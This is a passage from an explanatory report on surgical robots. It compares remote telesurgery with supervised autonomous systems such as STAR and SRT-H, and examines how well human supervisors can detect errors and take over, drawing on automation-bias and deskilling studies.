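The best evidence of a benefit comes from a more limited kind of remote surgery. Ben Hmido, Abder Rahim and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Telesurgery Versus Local Minimally Invasive Surgery*, searched for studies that compared remote with local surgery in living patients. Their search ended in August 2025, before the randomised trial appeared, and they found only one study. It covered 160 people with a broken pelvis at a hospital in Foshan, in southern China. For 80 of them, experts in Beijing, more than 2,000 kilometres away,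 planned the path of each screw and positioned the robot's arm. Surgeons in Foshan then inserted the guide pins and screws by hand. The Foshan team treated the other 80 with the same type of robot and no outside help.

Patients whose surgeons had help from Beijing lost less blood (a median of 20 ml against 50 ml) and were somewhat less likely to limp afterwards. Three of their 180 screws were badly placed, compared with nine of 213 in the other group, though that difference could be due to chance. Pelvic function and length of hospital stay were similar.

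Ben Hmido and colleagues point out that the extra experts, not the remote technology, may explain the better results. This is a serious flaw in a comparison of remote and local surgery, but much less of a problem for the access argument, since telesurgery is supposed to lend expertise to regional hospitals. However, the study was retrospective and does not explain how patients came to be in each group, so the benefit is uncertain.

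This division of labour also makes a lost connection less dangerous. If the link to Beijing had failed, the surgeons in Foshan would still have been with the patient and controlling the tools themselves. They would have lost advice and planning, which they managed without for the other 80 patients. Regional hospitals may be able to adopt this kind of help well before they can safely rely on a distant surgeon for a whole cancer operation.

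A proper test of whether telesurgery improves access to specialists would randomly assign patients at hospitals without one either to telesurgery there or to the care they would otherwise get, such as a transfer to the specialist's hospital or an operation by a visiting specialist. Researchers would need to record waiting times, families' travel costs, complications and cancer recurrence. Ben Hmido and colleagues found no data on costs or staffing, so it is unknown whether a robot, two consoles, a back-up network and a standby surgeon cost less than a patient's travel and lodging.

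## How supervised autonomous robots work and how their risks differ

The person supervising an autonomous robot is usually in the same room, so a network fault matters much less than in telesurgery. The main danger is that the robot misreads the tissue or follows a plan that no longer fits the patient.

### One stitch, from measurement to correction

The research robot STAR is an example of a supervised autonomous robot. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) used it to join two cut ends of small bowel through keyhole incisions. One robotic arm holds a motorised suturing tool and another holds the camera.

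The robot first has to find the tissue. The team puts markers on the corners of the bowel, and a near-infrared camera can detect them even through a film of blood. Breathing moves the bowel, so the software waits for the pause between breaths before it measures the surface in three dimensions. It identified the pauses correctly in about 92% of breathing cycles on artificial bowel and in 90% of a sample of images from live pigs.

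The robot then plans two possible rows of stitches, one evenly spaced and one with extra stitches in the corners, where it is harder to prevent leaks. It discards any plan in which it predicts the tool will hit the tissue. The operator chooses and approves a plan using a flat camera image, without the depth that a da Vinci surgeon sees.

Next, the robot places one stitch, waits while an assistant clears the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight. It then measures the tissue again. If the bowel has moved more than three millimetres, the robot alerts the operator, who starts and approves a new plan. Otherwise it suggests keeping the current plan. The plan puts each stitch three millimetres from the edge of the tissue, so a shift just under the limit could leave the needle almost at the edge without triggering an alert.

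STAR can detect that the bowel has moved but not that a stitch has missed. The operator has to notice when the thread has not caught both layers, adjust the position slightly and have the robot repeat the stitch.

The operator can therefore intervene at several points, but intervening later carries more risk. Rejecting a bad plan only takes time. Interrupting a stitch requires a quick reaction, and a stitch that has to be repeated has already left a hole in the wrong place.

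### Cutting bone to an approved plan

With a bone-cutting robot such as TSolution One, the surgeon can study the plan for as long as necessary before the operation. The result then depends on how accurately the computer aligns the scan with the patient's bone, a step called registration.

In a common method, the surgeon touches points on the bone with a probe whose position the robot can measure. The computer looks for the rotation R and the shift t that bring the scan closest to those points, by making this sum as small as possible:

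Σ |R pᵢ + t − qᵢ|²

Here pᵢ is a point on the scan and qᵢ is the matching point on the patient. The matches are often unknown at the start, so the computer estimates them, calculates the fit, updates the matches and repeats until the fit stops improving.

A close fit at the touched points doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere. If the surgeon touches only a small patch of bone, the scan can fit that patch well while being slightly turned. The resulting error grows with distance:

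error ≈ distance from the touched points × sin(angle of the error)

If the scan is turned by one degree, a cut 100 millimetres from the patch will be 1.7 millimetres out of place. The surgeon can check for this by touching a landmark that the computer did not use for the alignment and seeing whether the probe appears in the right place on the screen.

The robot also has boundaries that its tool should not cross. On a machine like Mako, the resistance grows as the surgeon pushes the tool further past the boundary:

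resisting force = stiffness × distance past the boundary

If the boundary has a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre, a surgeon pressing with 40 newtons would get two millimetres past it. A robot that moves its own cutter can instead reject any path outside the planned shape, and stop if its sensors show the tool leaving that shape.

These boundaries come from the same scan as the plan, so they share its alignment errors. If the alignment is off by two millimetres, the robot could cut into healthy bone, or a nerve beside it, while all its own measurements showed the tool inside the permitted area.

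Patient movement causes a similar problem. One solution is to clamp the leg and use a sensor to detect any slip. If the bone moves, the robot stops, and the team has to repeat the alignment before the robot can continue. Another solution is to fix markers to the bone and track them with a camera, so the plan and its boundaries follow the bone. But the robot has to stop whenever someone blocks the camera's view.

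Tracking can also introduce an error. If someone knocks a marker loose, the computer detects the movement and shifts the plan to match, even though the bone hasn't moved. The team can detect the mistake by touching the landmark again, but only if they think to do so.

When a bone-cutting robot stops and cannot be restarted, the surgeon can usually finish with an ordinary saw and cutting guides. The bone holds its shape in the meantime, but nothing can restore bone the robot has already removed.

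A few soft organs also suit this approach. The AquaBeam can cut the prostate to a plan because the surgeon draws the plan during the same operation, leaving the organ little time to change. CyberKnife treats brain and spine tumours with beams of radiation. These tumours stay in place because the robot never touches the tissue and the surrounding bone holds them still. In 2022, Saeidi and colleagues considered CyberKnife the most advanced autonomous system in use.

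### How well STAR sewed

Saeidi and colleagues first tested STAR on five pieces of artificial bowel, which moved as bowel does when a patient breathes. STAR placed 118 stitches, and the operator had to correct its position 20 times, mostly in the corners. The average correction was 3.1 millimetres.

Four surgeons did the same task with a da Vinci and with conventional keyhole instruments. They pulled the needle out and tried again 0.44 times per stitch with the da Vinci and 1.03 times with conventional instruments. STAR needed 0.17 corrections per stitch. The comparison is a little uneven, because the surgeons' figures count their own second attempts, while STAR's counts errors that a person noticed and fixed.

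STAR took 55 minutes on average, compared with 32 for surgeons using the da Vinci. Replanning and supervision accounted for about 20 minutes of STAR's time, and the team had also limited the robot's speed.

The team then operated on four live pigs, this time requiring the operator to approve every firing of the needle. This is closer to keeping a human in the loop than to supervised autonomy. Of the 86 stitches, 29 still needed manual adjustment, about seven per animal. Tissue swelled and no longer fitted the tool's jaws, gas leaked from the abdomen, and the tool bent slightly where it passed through the body wall.

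All four pigs survived the planned week, and their wounds had healed much like those of a fifth pig that a surgeon had sewn by hand. The team then tested how much pressure each join could withstand. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's held 1.2 pounds per square inch, the highest pressure applied. STAR's other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12.

The experiment by Saeidi and colleagues shows that a robot can sew moving bowel inside a living animal, as long as a person corrects about a third of the stitches. Their conclusion that the robot could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins is too generous, because two of its four joins failed at less than a fifth of the pressure that the surgeon's join withstood, and there was only one surgeon's join to compare them with.

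### Learning to remove a gallbladder

STAR follows a procedure its engineers specified. Newer robots learn by imitation. Their software is trained on recordings of people operating and learns to predict what they would do next. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this method for the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery connected to the organ.

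The SRT-H system has two levels. A planner uses recent endoscope images to write an instruction in ordinary English, such as "grab gallbladder". A second model turns the instruction and the camera images into movements of a da Vinci robot's arms. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, the planner issues a new instruction every three seconds, and the second model generates about two seconds of movement at a time.

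The planner also checks whether something has gone wrong and, if so, replaces the main instruction with a correction, such as "move the right gripper away from me". To train it to do this, the researchers deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how to recover. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), reports about 18,000 demonstrations in total. The published dataset, *ImitateCholec*, contains a similar number, with about 20 hours of recordings from 34 pig gallbladders outside the body.

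Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, also outside the body. It completed all 17 steps on each one. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per procedure. In one case, the clip applier was heading for both tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to a single tube.

Nobody steered the robot or corrected its movements, but it paused automatically for people to swap its tools and load new clips, which a nurse would do in an ordinary robotic operation. In a preliminary comparison, it was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were shorter and smoother.

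The ability to recover matters because small failure rates add up over a long procedure. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the operation, the chance of completing 17 steps is

p¹⁷

To complete 17 steps without an error nine times out of ten, the robot would need to get each step right 99.4% of the time. SRT-H's planner chose the right next step 97% of the time, which would give only a 60% chance of 17 correct choices in a row. The robot still completed all eight procedures, so most of the planner's wrong choices must have been harmless or reversible.

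A robot can try again after a missed grasp, but it can't undo a cut through the wrong tube. The planner was least accurate when choosing the right correction from 18 possibilities, which it did 70% of the time. That may be good enough while the gripper is still moving towards its target, because the planner can choose again three seconds later.

Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%. None of the organs bled or moved with breathing, though the robot also worked with red dye that imitated blood. The test did not include freeing the gallbladder from the liver, another major part of the operation.

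A supervisor can read in the English instructions what the robot is about to attempt and, in this design, can correct it by speaking. However, the instructions describe the planned action, which may not match what the gripper is doing. For example, the screen could show the correct instruction, "Clip the left tube", while the clip applier closes on both tubes.

### Live animals in 2026

Yee, Oh and colleagues reported in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (September 2026) that a learned system had removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. They believe this was the first time a learned system had used an electric cutting current in a living animal. Others had taught robots to pull tissue aside, pick up gauze and place clips in live animals, but without current.

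The team collected its training data by attaching sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments. It recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits, about two and a quarter hours in total, and tested the system on four others. A surgeon positioned the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any time. In the three successful operations, the robot worked for 15 to 34 seconds, from reaching for the appendix to cutting it off, without the surgeon touching the instruments. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

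The fourth attempt failed at the handover. One arm started in an awkward position, and a safety check on its joints stopped it before it moved towards the tissue. A person finished that operation by hand. A fail-safe state should work this way, and it was possible here because a robot can easily measure when a joint is near its limit.

The robot was less independent than the result suggests. It controlled how it moved, but the surgeon decided when to cut, pressing a key to tell the robot which of four stages it had reached: approaching with the grasper, lifting, approaching with the cutter, or cutting. Software was supposed to recognise the stage from the video, but it matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

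Yee and colleagues also found that a system can imitate surgeons more closely and yet be less safe. They compared versions of the system in which different amounts of the vision software had been retrained. As the average difference between the robot's movements and the surgeon's recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, the share of simulated runs with dangerous strain on the ports rose from 6% to 69%. A low error on recorded data is therefore poor evidence that a surgical robot is safe, and developers have to test how it behaves when its own movements change what happens next.

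Robots have carried out longer tasks when the tasks were less dangerous. Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, had a robot control the camera while surgeons removed kidneys from two live pigs. The robot ran without intervention for 90.8% of an expert's operation, with interruptions only to wipe the lens. With a less experienced surgeon, the figure was 76.6%, and people had to take over the camera four times.

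Many of those interventions followed unexpected events, such as leaking fluid and swollen bowel. The software mistook the swollen bowel for connective tissue and moved the camera when it should not have. The robot was therefore least reliable when the operation was going badly and the surgeon most needed a steady view. The mistake caused no injury, but a robot that made it while holding a cutting instrument could puncture the bowel.

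*An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* (2026) describes a robot that shares the work with a person who controls a second instrument. The paper reports that a learned system grasped bowel and pulled it aside in 17 of 20 attempts.

### What robots do by themselves on patients

Robots already remove tissue from patients without a surgeon steering the tool, but only in narrow tasks with an approved plan. The ARTAS hair-transplant robot is probably the most autonomous surgical machine in ordinary use, judged by how much it decides during the task, because it adapts to each follicle. Bone-milling robots such as TSolution One decide less while they work, but their mistakes can do much more harm.

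There appears to be no published operation in which a robot cut or sewed a patient's internal soft tissue using movements learned from surgeons. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) also reports that surgeons still control operations in hospitals. Tests on three rabbits and eight gallbladders outside the body provide far less evidence than a hospital would need.

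News about surgical robots can make it hard to tell how much a robot does by itself. *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) reports on operations in which surgeons controlled the robots remotely, although its headline suggests autonomous surgery. In November 2026, the implant maker Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced a new category of technology called "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy". The name does not correspond to a level on either of the main scales, so a hospital would still have to ask which movements the robot makes by itself.

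### How the risks compare with teleoperation

A surgeon can make a mistake with any robot, but teleoperation mainly adds the risk that a competent surgeon's commands arrive late, distorted or not at all. Many of these faults are easy to detect because they change something measurable, such as the time between data packets. Surgeons may also notice that the instruments no longer follow their hand movements.

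An autonomous robot can do the wrong thing even when every signal arrives on time and it moves exactly as its software commands. No alarm sounds in such cases because no measurement has crossed a limit.

| | Teleoperation | Robot cutting to an approved plan | Robot adapting to soft tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of a wrong movement | Surgeon's mistake; late, lost or altered commands | Bad plan, poor alignment, undetected movement of the patient | Misread tissue, wrong choice of step, inaccurate movement |
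| Who can detect it | Surgeon, by eye and hand; the system, if data go missing | Surgeon, by checking a landmark; the robot, if it senses the movement | Supervisor, if the error is visible; the robot, if its checks cover it |
| Time available | Depends on the surgeon's speed and the latency | Minutes before cutting starts, then often seconds or less | Often seconds or less, at a speed set by the robot |
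| Effect of a lost connection | Surgeon loses control and the robot stops | None if the supervisor is in the room | None if the supervisor is in the room |
| Fallback | Local surgeon at a second console or the table | Realign, or finish with ordinary bone tools | Take over by teleoperation or by hand, perhaps in mid-stitch |

If the supervisor is somewhere else, a lost connection leaves the robot working unwatched, unless its designers have made it stop.

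The rabbit robot's cutting current could flow only if the software's request was strong enough and came twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed and the operator's safety switch was set to allow it. These conditions protect against a stray signal or a current in open jaws. They don't test whether the jaws are holding the appendix or healthy bowel, so the surgeon must judge that.

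Even if the surgeon has approved a correct plan and the robot follows it precisely, the robot will cut in the wrong place if the plan is misaligned with the bone. The screen will still show the cutter where it should be. To catch the error, the surgeon has to look at the bone instead of relying on the screen, and a two-millimetre error may be hard to see among blood and bone fragments.

In teleoperation, the person who notices a problem usually made the movement and knows what it was for, whereas the supervisor of an autonomous robot first has to work out the movement's purpose.

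### Whether autonomy can be safer

The main argument for autonomy is consistency. A robot doesn't get tired, and Saeidi and colleagues hope autonomous robots could give patients the same standard of surgery whatever the surgeon's experience. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* reports that early experiments in sewing soft tissue showed supervised autonomy can match or surpass experts on precision and consistency.

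The evidence from artificial bowel is less clear than that. The figures below are for the distance between neighbouring stitches.

| | STAR | da Vinci | Conventional keyhole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spacing | 3.05 mm | 1.58 mm | 2.28 mm |
| Standard deviation | 0.80 mm | 0.65 mm | 1.04 mm |
| Standard deviation ÷ average | 26% | 41% | 45% |

Saeidi and colleagues measured variation in stitch spacing relative to the average spacing, because they reasoned that stitches placed closer together naturally vary less. By this measure, STAR was the most consistent. In millimetres, however, the surgeons using the da Vinci varied less than STAR in both spacing and depth. The standard deviation of stitch depth was 0.91 millimetres for STAR and 0.55 for the da Vinci.

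The right measure depends on what makes a join leak. If the widest gaps matter most, the surgeons using the da Vinci did better, since a gap two standard deviations above average was about 2.9 millimetres for them and 4.7 for STAR. But STAR stayed close to the three-millimetre spacing that the team had chosen to prevent leaks, and fluid flowed most smoothly through its joins. STAR was clearly more consistent than conventional keyhole surgery, but its advantage over teleoperation is doubtful.

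In the rabbit experiment, the team set a limit of five millimetres on how far an instrument could deviate sideways at its port, because pushing against the port strains the body wall. Under the learned system, the deviation never exceeded 0.84 millimetres. Every breach of the limit that day happened while a person was controlling the robot. This suggests that software can stay within a simple physical limit better than people do. But the successful runs lasted only 66 seconds in total, and people may have been doing more awkward work, such as setting up the instruments.

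The drawback of consistency is that a fault in a robot's software can affect every hospital that has installed the same version, whereas a surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients. If the software always misreads swollen bowel, a second identical robot checking the first would not catch the error.

An autonomous robot has no network delay within the task, because its camera, computer and motors are all beside the patient, but it has other delays. The rabbit robot carried out five short steps a second and replanned after every three, or about every 0.6 seconds. SRT-H's planner could take up to three seconds to respond to a change that called for a different instruction. A remote surgeon with a total latency of 170 milliseconds and a reaction time of a quarter of a second would respond in less than half a second.

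Autonomy could still help when the surgeon is very far away. In teleoperation, the delay slows every small movement that the surgeon checks by eye, as in Zhang and colleagues' pegboard experiment. If a distant surgeon only had to approve each stitch and a robot beside the patient did the rest, the delay would matter about once per stitch. A half-second delay would then add about ten seconds to an operation with 20 stitches.

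The surgeon's ability to stop the robot would not improve in the same way, because the robot would still keep moving during the latency. If the needle moves at ten millimetres a second, a surgeon in the room who reacts in a quarter of a second could stop it after 2.5 millimetres. With half a second of latency, it would travel 7.5 millimetres before stopping.

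## Whether a supervisor can notice an error and take over

In supervised autonomy, a person has to stop the robot before its mistake injures the patient. That works only if four conditions hold:

- the supervisor can see the error
- the supervisor understands what is going wrong and what to do about it
- the supervisor has the authority to intervene and a control that works
- the supervisor acts before the harm happens

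The supervisor can prevent an injury only if all four conditions hold. Even if each held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the supervisor would prevent only about two-thirds of injuries.

A supervisor's view depends partly on where they sit. A surgeon at a console sees the tissue up close but has a poor view of the table, the patient and the robot's arms, and *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* describes arm collisions as a common result. Colleagues at the table can make up for this if they stay alert, but they may lose interest when the robot leaves them little to do, and more autonomy would leave everyone in the room with even less. Some errors, such as a misaligned bone-cutting plan, may not be visible from anywhere in the room.

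A supervisor most needs to understand the situation once the robot has stopped. If a sewing robot halts with its needle halfway through the bowel, the tissue may have moved, the thread may have snagged, or the software may have lost track of the needle. Each problem calls for a different response.

A nurse or trainee who sees the error first may hesitate to halt a senior surgeon's operation. A hospital can solve this by letting anyone in the room press the stop button. But stopping the robot is not always enough, because if it has already opened an artery, someone has to be able to close it.

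### The time budget

Whether the supervisor can act before the harm happens is a matter of arithmetic:

notice + decide + act + system delay < time to harm

The system delay covers the age of the picture and the time the robot takes to stop after someone presses the button.

A cutter moving at 10 millimetres a second reaches a nerve two millimetres away in 0.2 seconds. A person who is only waiting for a light to come on takes about a quarter of a second to press a button, so no supervisor could stop the cutter in time.

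A real supervisor also has to recognise that the movement is wrong. For example, it might take 0.4 seconds to notice, 0.3 to decide, 0.2 to press the button and 0.1 for the system to respond, a total of one second. The table shows the effect of slowing the tool, and of a connection that adds half a second of delay.

| Tool speed | Supervisor | Time needed | Time to harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
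| 10 mm/s | In the room | 1.0 s | 0.2 s | 0.8 s too late |
| 10 mm/s | Distant | 1.5 s | 0.2 s | 1.3 s too late |
| 1 mm/s | In the room | 1.0 s | 2.0 s | 1.0 s to spare |
| 1 mm/s | Distant | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 0.5 s to spare |

The highest speed at which the supervisor can still help is the spare distance divided by the time needed. With two millimetres to spare, the limit is 2 millimetres a second for a supervisor in the room and 1.3 for the remote one.

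Slowing the whole operation that much would add a lot of time, since a 100-millimetre cut takes 10 seconds at the higher speed and 100 at the lower one. Slowing down only for the last two millimetres before the nerve adds less than two seconds, but the robot's estimate of the nerve's position must be accurate. If the nerve is two millimetres closer than estimated, the robot will start to slow down only when it reaches the nerve.

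When the cutter stops automatically at a set boundary, the stop does not depend on how quickly the supervisor reacts. The supervisor must then check that the boundary is in the right place, which they can do without hurry before cutting starts.

If the robot stops for approval two millimetres from the nerve, the surgeon can study the next movement for as long as they like. Once they approve it, they again have 0.2 seconds to notice an error and take over. The pause therefore lets the surgeon reject a bad plan, but it doesn't protect the patient if the robot slips while carrying out an approved movement.

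The supervisor can respond only once the error becomes visible, which may be well after the software has made it. If the cutter's path looks normal for the first of the two millimetres, half the available time has passed before the supervisor can notice anything wrong.

Many errors leave the supervisor much more time to respond. A stitch too close to the edge of the bowel may not leak until after the operation, so the surgeon can look at it for a minute and have the robot sew another. The same person could therefore supervise a sewing robot reliably but be unable to intervene in time when a robot is cutting quickly.

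### Supervising from another city

A remote supervisor sees each error after a delay, and the command to stop takes time to reach the robot. The image may also be less sharp, which makes errors slower to notice.

If the connection fails, the robot must not carry on unsupervised. One way to prevent this is to give it permission to move that expires unless renewed. While the picture is up to date and the supervisor is in position, the supervisor's console renews the permission by sending a short signal several times a second. If the signals stop arriving, the robot pauses. If each permission lasts 0.3 seconds, a tool moving at 10 millimetres a second travels at most three millimetres after the last signal arrives. A shorter permission causes more unnecessary stops, as with the timers used in teleoperation.

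Autonomy also makes one helpful thing possible. In teleoperation, nobody can show the surgeon's next movement in advance, because the surgeon has not made it yet. An autonomous robot's software has to work out a movement before the motors carry it out. The gallbladder robot SRT-H generates about two seconds of movement at a time. If a robot displayed such a plan and waited two seconds before carrying it out, the budget would become

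notice + decide + act + system delay < preview time + time to harm

Even at 10 millimetres a second, the distant supervisor would then have 2.2 seconds for a task that takes 1.5. But the robot would be acting on a two-second-old view of the tissue, which may have moved since then with the patient's breathing. The preview also shows only errors that are visible in the plan.

It might be safer to split the job. The remote specialist would approve plans, where a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter, and a local surgeon beside the patient would watch the robot move with a hand on the stop button. Either person should be able to stop the robot, but restarting it should require both. Otherwise the remote specialist, looking at a delayed image, might restart a robot that the local surgeon had just stopped because of bleeding. The local surgeon would still need the skills to take over after an outage.

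These arguments are about design, and there are no results to test them against because hardly anyone has tried supervising an autonomous surgical robot from a distance.

### What experiments with surgeons have measured

The most direct test of supervision would be to plant errors in a robot's work and record how many the surgeon catches and how quickly, but such tests are rare. Nagy and Haidegger regarded time as the most important factor in a handover, yet in 2022 they found that researchers automating parts of operations seldom assessed handovers. Developers of self-driving cars and image-guided surgery much more often tested how well people and machines worked together.

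Most experiments have instead tested whether automation makes the work faster or easier. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) lists studies in which a robot assisted a person who was operating, usually by moving the camera. In one study with ten participants, automatic camera movement cut task time by about a quarter and reduced workload. A robot that detected blood and suctioned it away also reduced workload. In another experiment, users said they felt most confident when the camera moved automatically.

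A lighter workload could help a supervisor by leaving more attention for the robot, but it could also let their attention wander. A supervisor's confidence in the robot is useful only if it drops when the robot starts to go wrong, and workload questionnaires don't test whether it does.

The University of Leeds compared three levels of assistance for steering a capsule through a simulated colon. According to The Robot Report, ten people without expert training had 20 minutes to reach a target. They succeeded 58% of the time when they controlled the robot directly, 96% when software helped them steer, and 100% when the robot navigated by itself and they could override it. This is good evidence that autonomy helps beginners navigate, but it provides little evidence about supervision, because the success rate measures how often people reached the target, not how quickly they would have noticed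 a wrong turn.

The pig operations with STAR are more relevant because they show that a person can see and correct a badly aimed stitch. They don't show how quickly a person can do this, because the robot waited for approval every time.

*Automation in Surgery* surveyed 213 German surgeons from 94 hospitals about navigation systems, which show an instrument's position on the patient's scan. The surgeons reported fairly high trust in the systems and reliance on them. They thought navigation improved their awareness of the situation but shifted their workload rather than reducing it, and they saw loss of skill as a possible risk only for inexperienced surgeons. Surveys are a weak way to study missed errors, though, because surgeons can't report errors they never noticed.

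A better experiment would not be difficult. Twenty surgeons could each watch a robot sew artificial bowel for an hour, with three errors planted at unpredictable moments. The researchers would record how many errors each surgeon caught, how long they took to stop the robot, and whether their next action helped. Even if the surgeons caught all 60 errors, the true rate of misses could still be about 5%, but we would know far more than we do now.

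### Analogies from driving, radiology and colonoscopy

Other fields have more detailed studies of people who monitor machines, but the results apply to surgery only by analogy because the tasks, people and consequences differ.

*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to robotic surgery in equipment, though not in task. A da Vinci console served as a driving simulator, with steering-wheel parts on the hand controls. Fifteen licensed drivers kept their heads out of the console and typed a text message while the car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds. An alarm then handed them control three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. The pedestrian had stepped into the road in half the scenarios, and the alarm was false in the rest.

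The drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to first move the controls, which was nearly all the time they had. In 2.7 seconds, a surgical tool moving at 10 millimetres a second would travel 27 millimetres. A surgeon who was watching the robot should react much faster than a driver who was texting, so these figures better illustrate the effect of looking away.

In a study of 15 drivers, avoiding a crash seemed to depend on how well the drivers understood the scene, as measured by a questionnaire after each run. In the last two of the four scenarios, drivers with better answers had clearly fewer collisions. Takeover times were almost the same for drivers who crashed and those who didn't. Over the four runs, the drivers' understanding improved but their takeover times did not. The small sample makes this tentative, but it suggests that a surgeon's first quick movement after taking over may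 help little if they don't yet know what the robot was doing.

Experience can also affect when supervisors intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a mobile robot that was going to fail at a set point. Novices waited for obvious signs, such as the robot being stuck near a wall, while people who knew the robot's behaviour could give it more time to recover. Giving a mobile robot more time is sensible when it is stuck in a corner, but doing the same with a surgical robot cutting near an artery would use up the time available to intervene.

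Attention also fades. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for rare double jumps, a task modelled on watching a radar screen. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. STAR's operator had to watch for longer than that but often had something to do, which probably helped. A more reliable robot would give its operator less to do, so supervising it would be more like Mackworth's task.

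Even an attentive person may accept a wrong suggestion because it comes from a machine, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

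| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. A surgeon who approves a robot's suture plan also has a plausible answer already on the screen. But the surgeon has an advantage, being able to check the plan against the tissue and soon see the result of each stitch. It is hard to say whether real errors would be easier or harder to catch than those in the study, since a working system should be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40.

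The evidence on skill loss comes mainly from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors did without AI before and after their hospitals introduced it. According to *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, the share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.1%. The obvious explanation is that the doctors had got used to having the software look for adenomas, but other things could also have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients.

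*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The figures show how often the doctors found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
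|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse without AI than at the start. The experienced doctors hardly changed at any stage. Their plausible range after the AI phase was roughly 23% to 31%, so they may have lost a little skill, but probably not as much as the Polish figures suggest. The two studies counted different kinds of growth, and most of the Norwegian doctors did only about 70 to 310 colonoscopies with AI, which may be too few for habits to change.

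Together, the studies make some loss of skill plausible but far from certain. The Norwegian result for beginners is worrying for a different reason: they found more while using the software, but the benefit did not clearly last once it was gone. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes testing surgical trainees for the same problem by checking whether they still perform well without the guidance.

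Surgeons may be at greater risk of losing skill than the colonoscopy findings suggest. Those doctors still steered the instrument and inspected the bowel, while the software only flagged possible abnormalities. A surgeon who supervises a suturing robot also stops practising the hand movements.

### Bainbridge's argument about skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mostly about industrial plant operators and pilots. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but can automate only the parts they understand well enough. The operator must still do the parts they could not automate, as well as watch the machine and take over when it fails.

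The machine usually fails when something out of the ordinary is happening, so the operator needs more skill than average then. But the operator has had less practice than before automation, because the machine has been doing the routine work. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant may do well because they learned the job by hand, but the next generation won't have that experience.

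If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or from more information than a person can take in, nobody can check each one as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the overall result looks acceptable.

STAR shows how this could develop in surgery. A surgeon who has to correct a third of the stitches gets plenty of practice and stays alert. Suppose a later version needs help with one stitch in a thousand, and the surgeon supervises 200 operations a year with 20 stitches each. That version would injure fewer patients overall, but the surgeon would make only four corrections a year. Those would probably be in swollen, bleeding or scarred tissue, where a surgeon out of practice would struggle most.

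Surgeons who operate with a da Vinci robot may already have to continue by hand if it shuts down, even if they have little experience of keyhole surgery without it. A surgeon who mostly supervised an autonomous robot could also get out of practice at teleoperation, and would need to keep up both teleoperation and manual surgery.

The usual reply is that training can replace the missing practice. *At the cutting edge* calls for surgeons to learn how to recognise a robot's errors and take over, and for hospitals to have protocols for converting to manual surgery. Airline pilots rehearse rare emergencies in simulators, and surgeons could do the same. A simulator can stage a failure every ten minutes, while a real robot might fail once every few months, so a surgeon could practise taking over more often in an afternoon than in a year of operating.

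Bainbridge recommended simulators and regular periods of manual control, but she noted that a simulator can contain only the failures its designers have thought of. The failure that the robot can't handle may well be one they haven't. Simulated practice is therefore better for teaching general skills, such as stopping bleeding quickly or working out what an instrument is holding, than for rehearsing a list of known faults.

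Mandatory manual practice avoids that limit because real patients vary without a designer having to imagine the variations. A department could require each surgeon to do, say, one operation in five without the autonomous function. If the robot is only as good as the surgeon, patients are no worse off. If it is clearly better, those patients get slightly worse care so that others will be safer when the robot fails, and they should know that before they agree. The harm is smallest if surgeons choose easy cases for manual practice, but easy cases also teach them the least about rescue.

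So the reply works, but it reduces the savings. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation, which needs help least often, might need the greatest investment in training. A hospital that buys a sewing robot to free up surgeons' time would have to set aside some of that time for practice.

### Robots that ask for help

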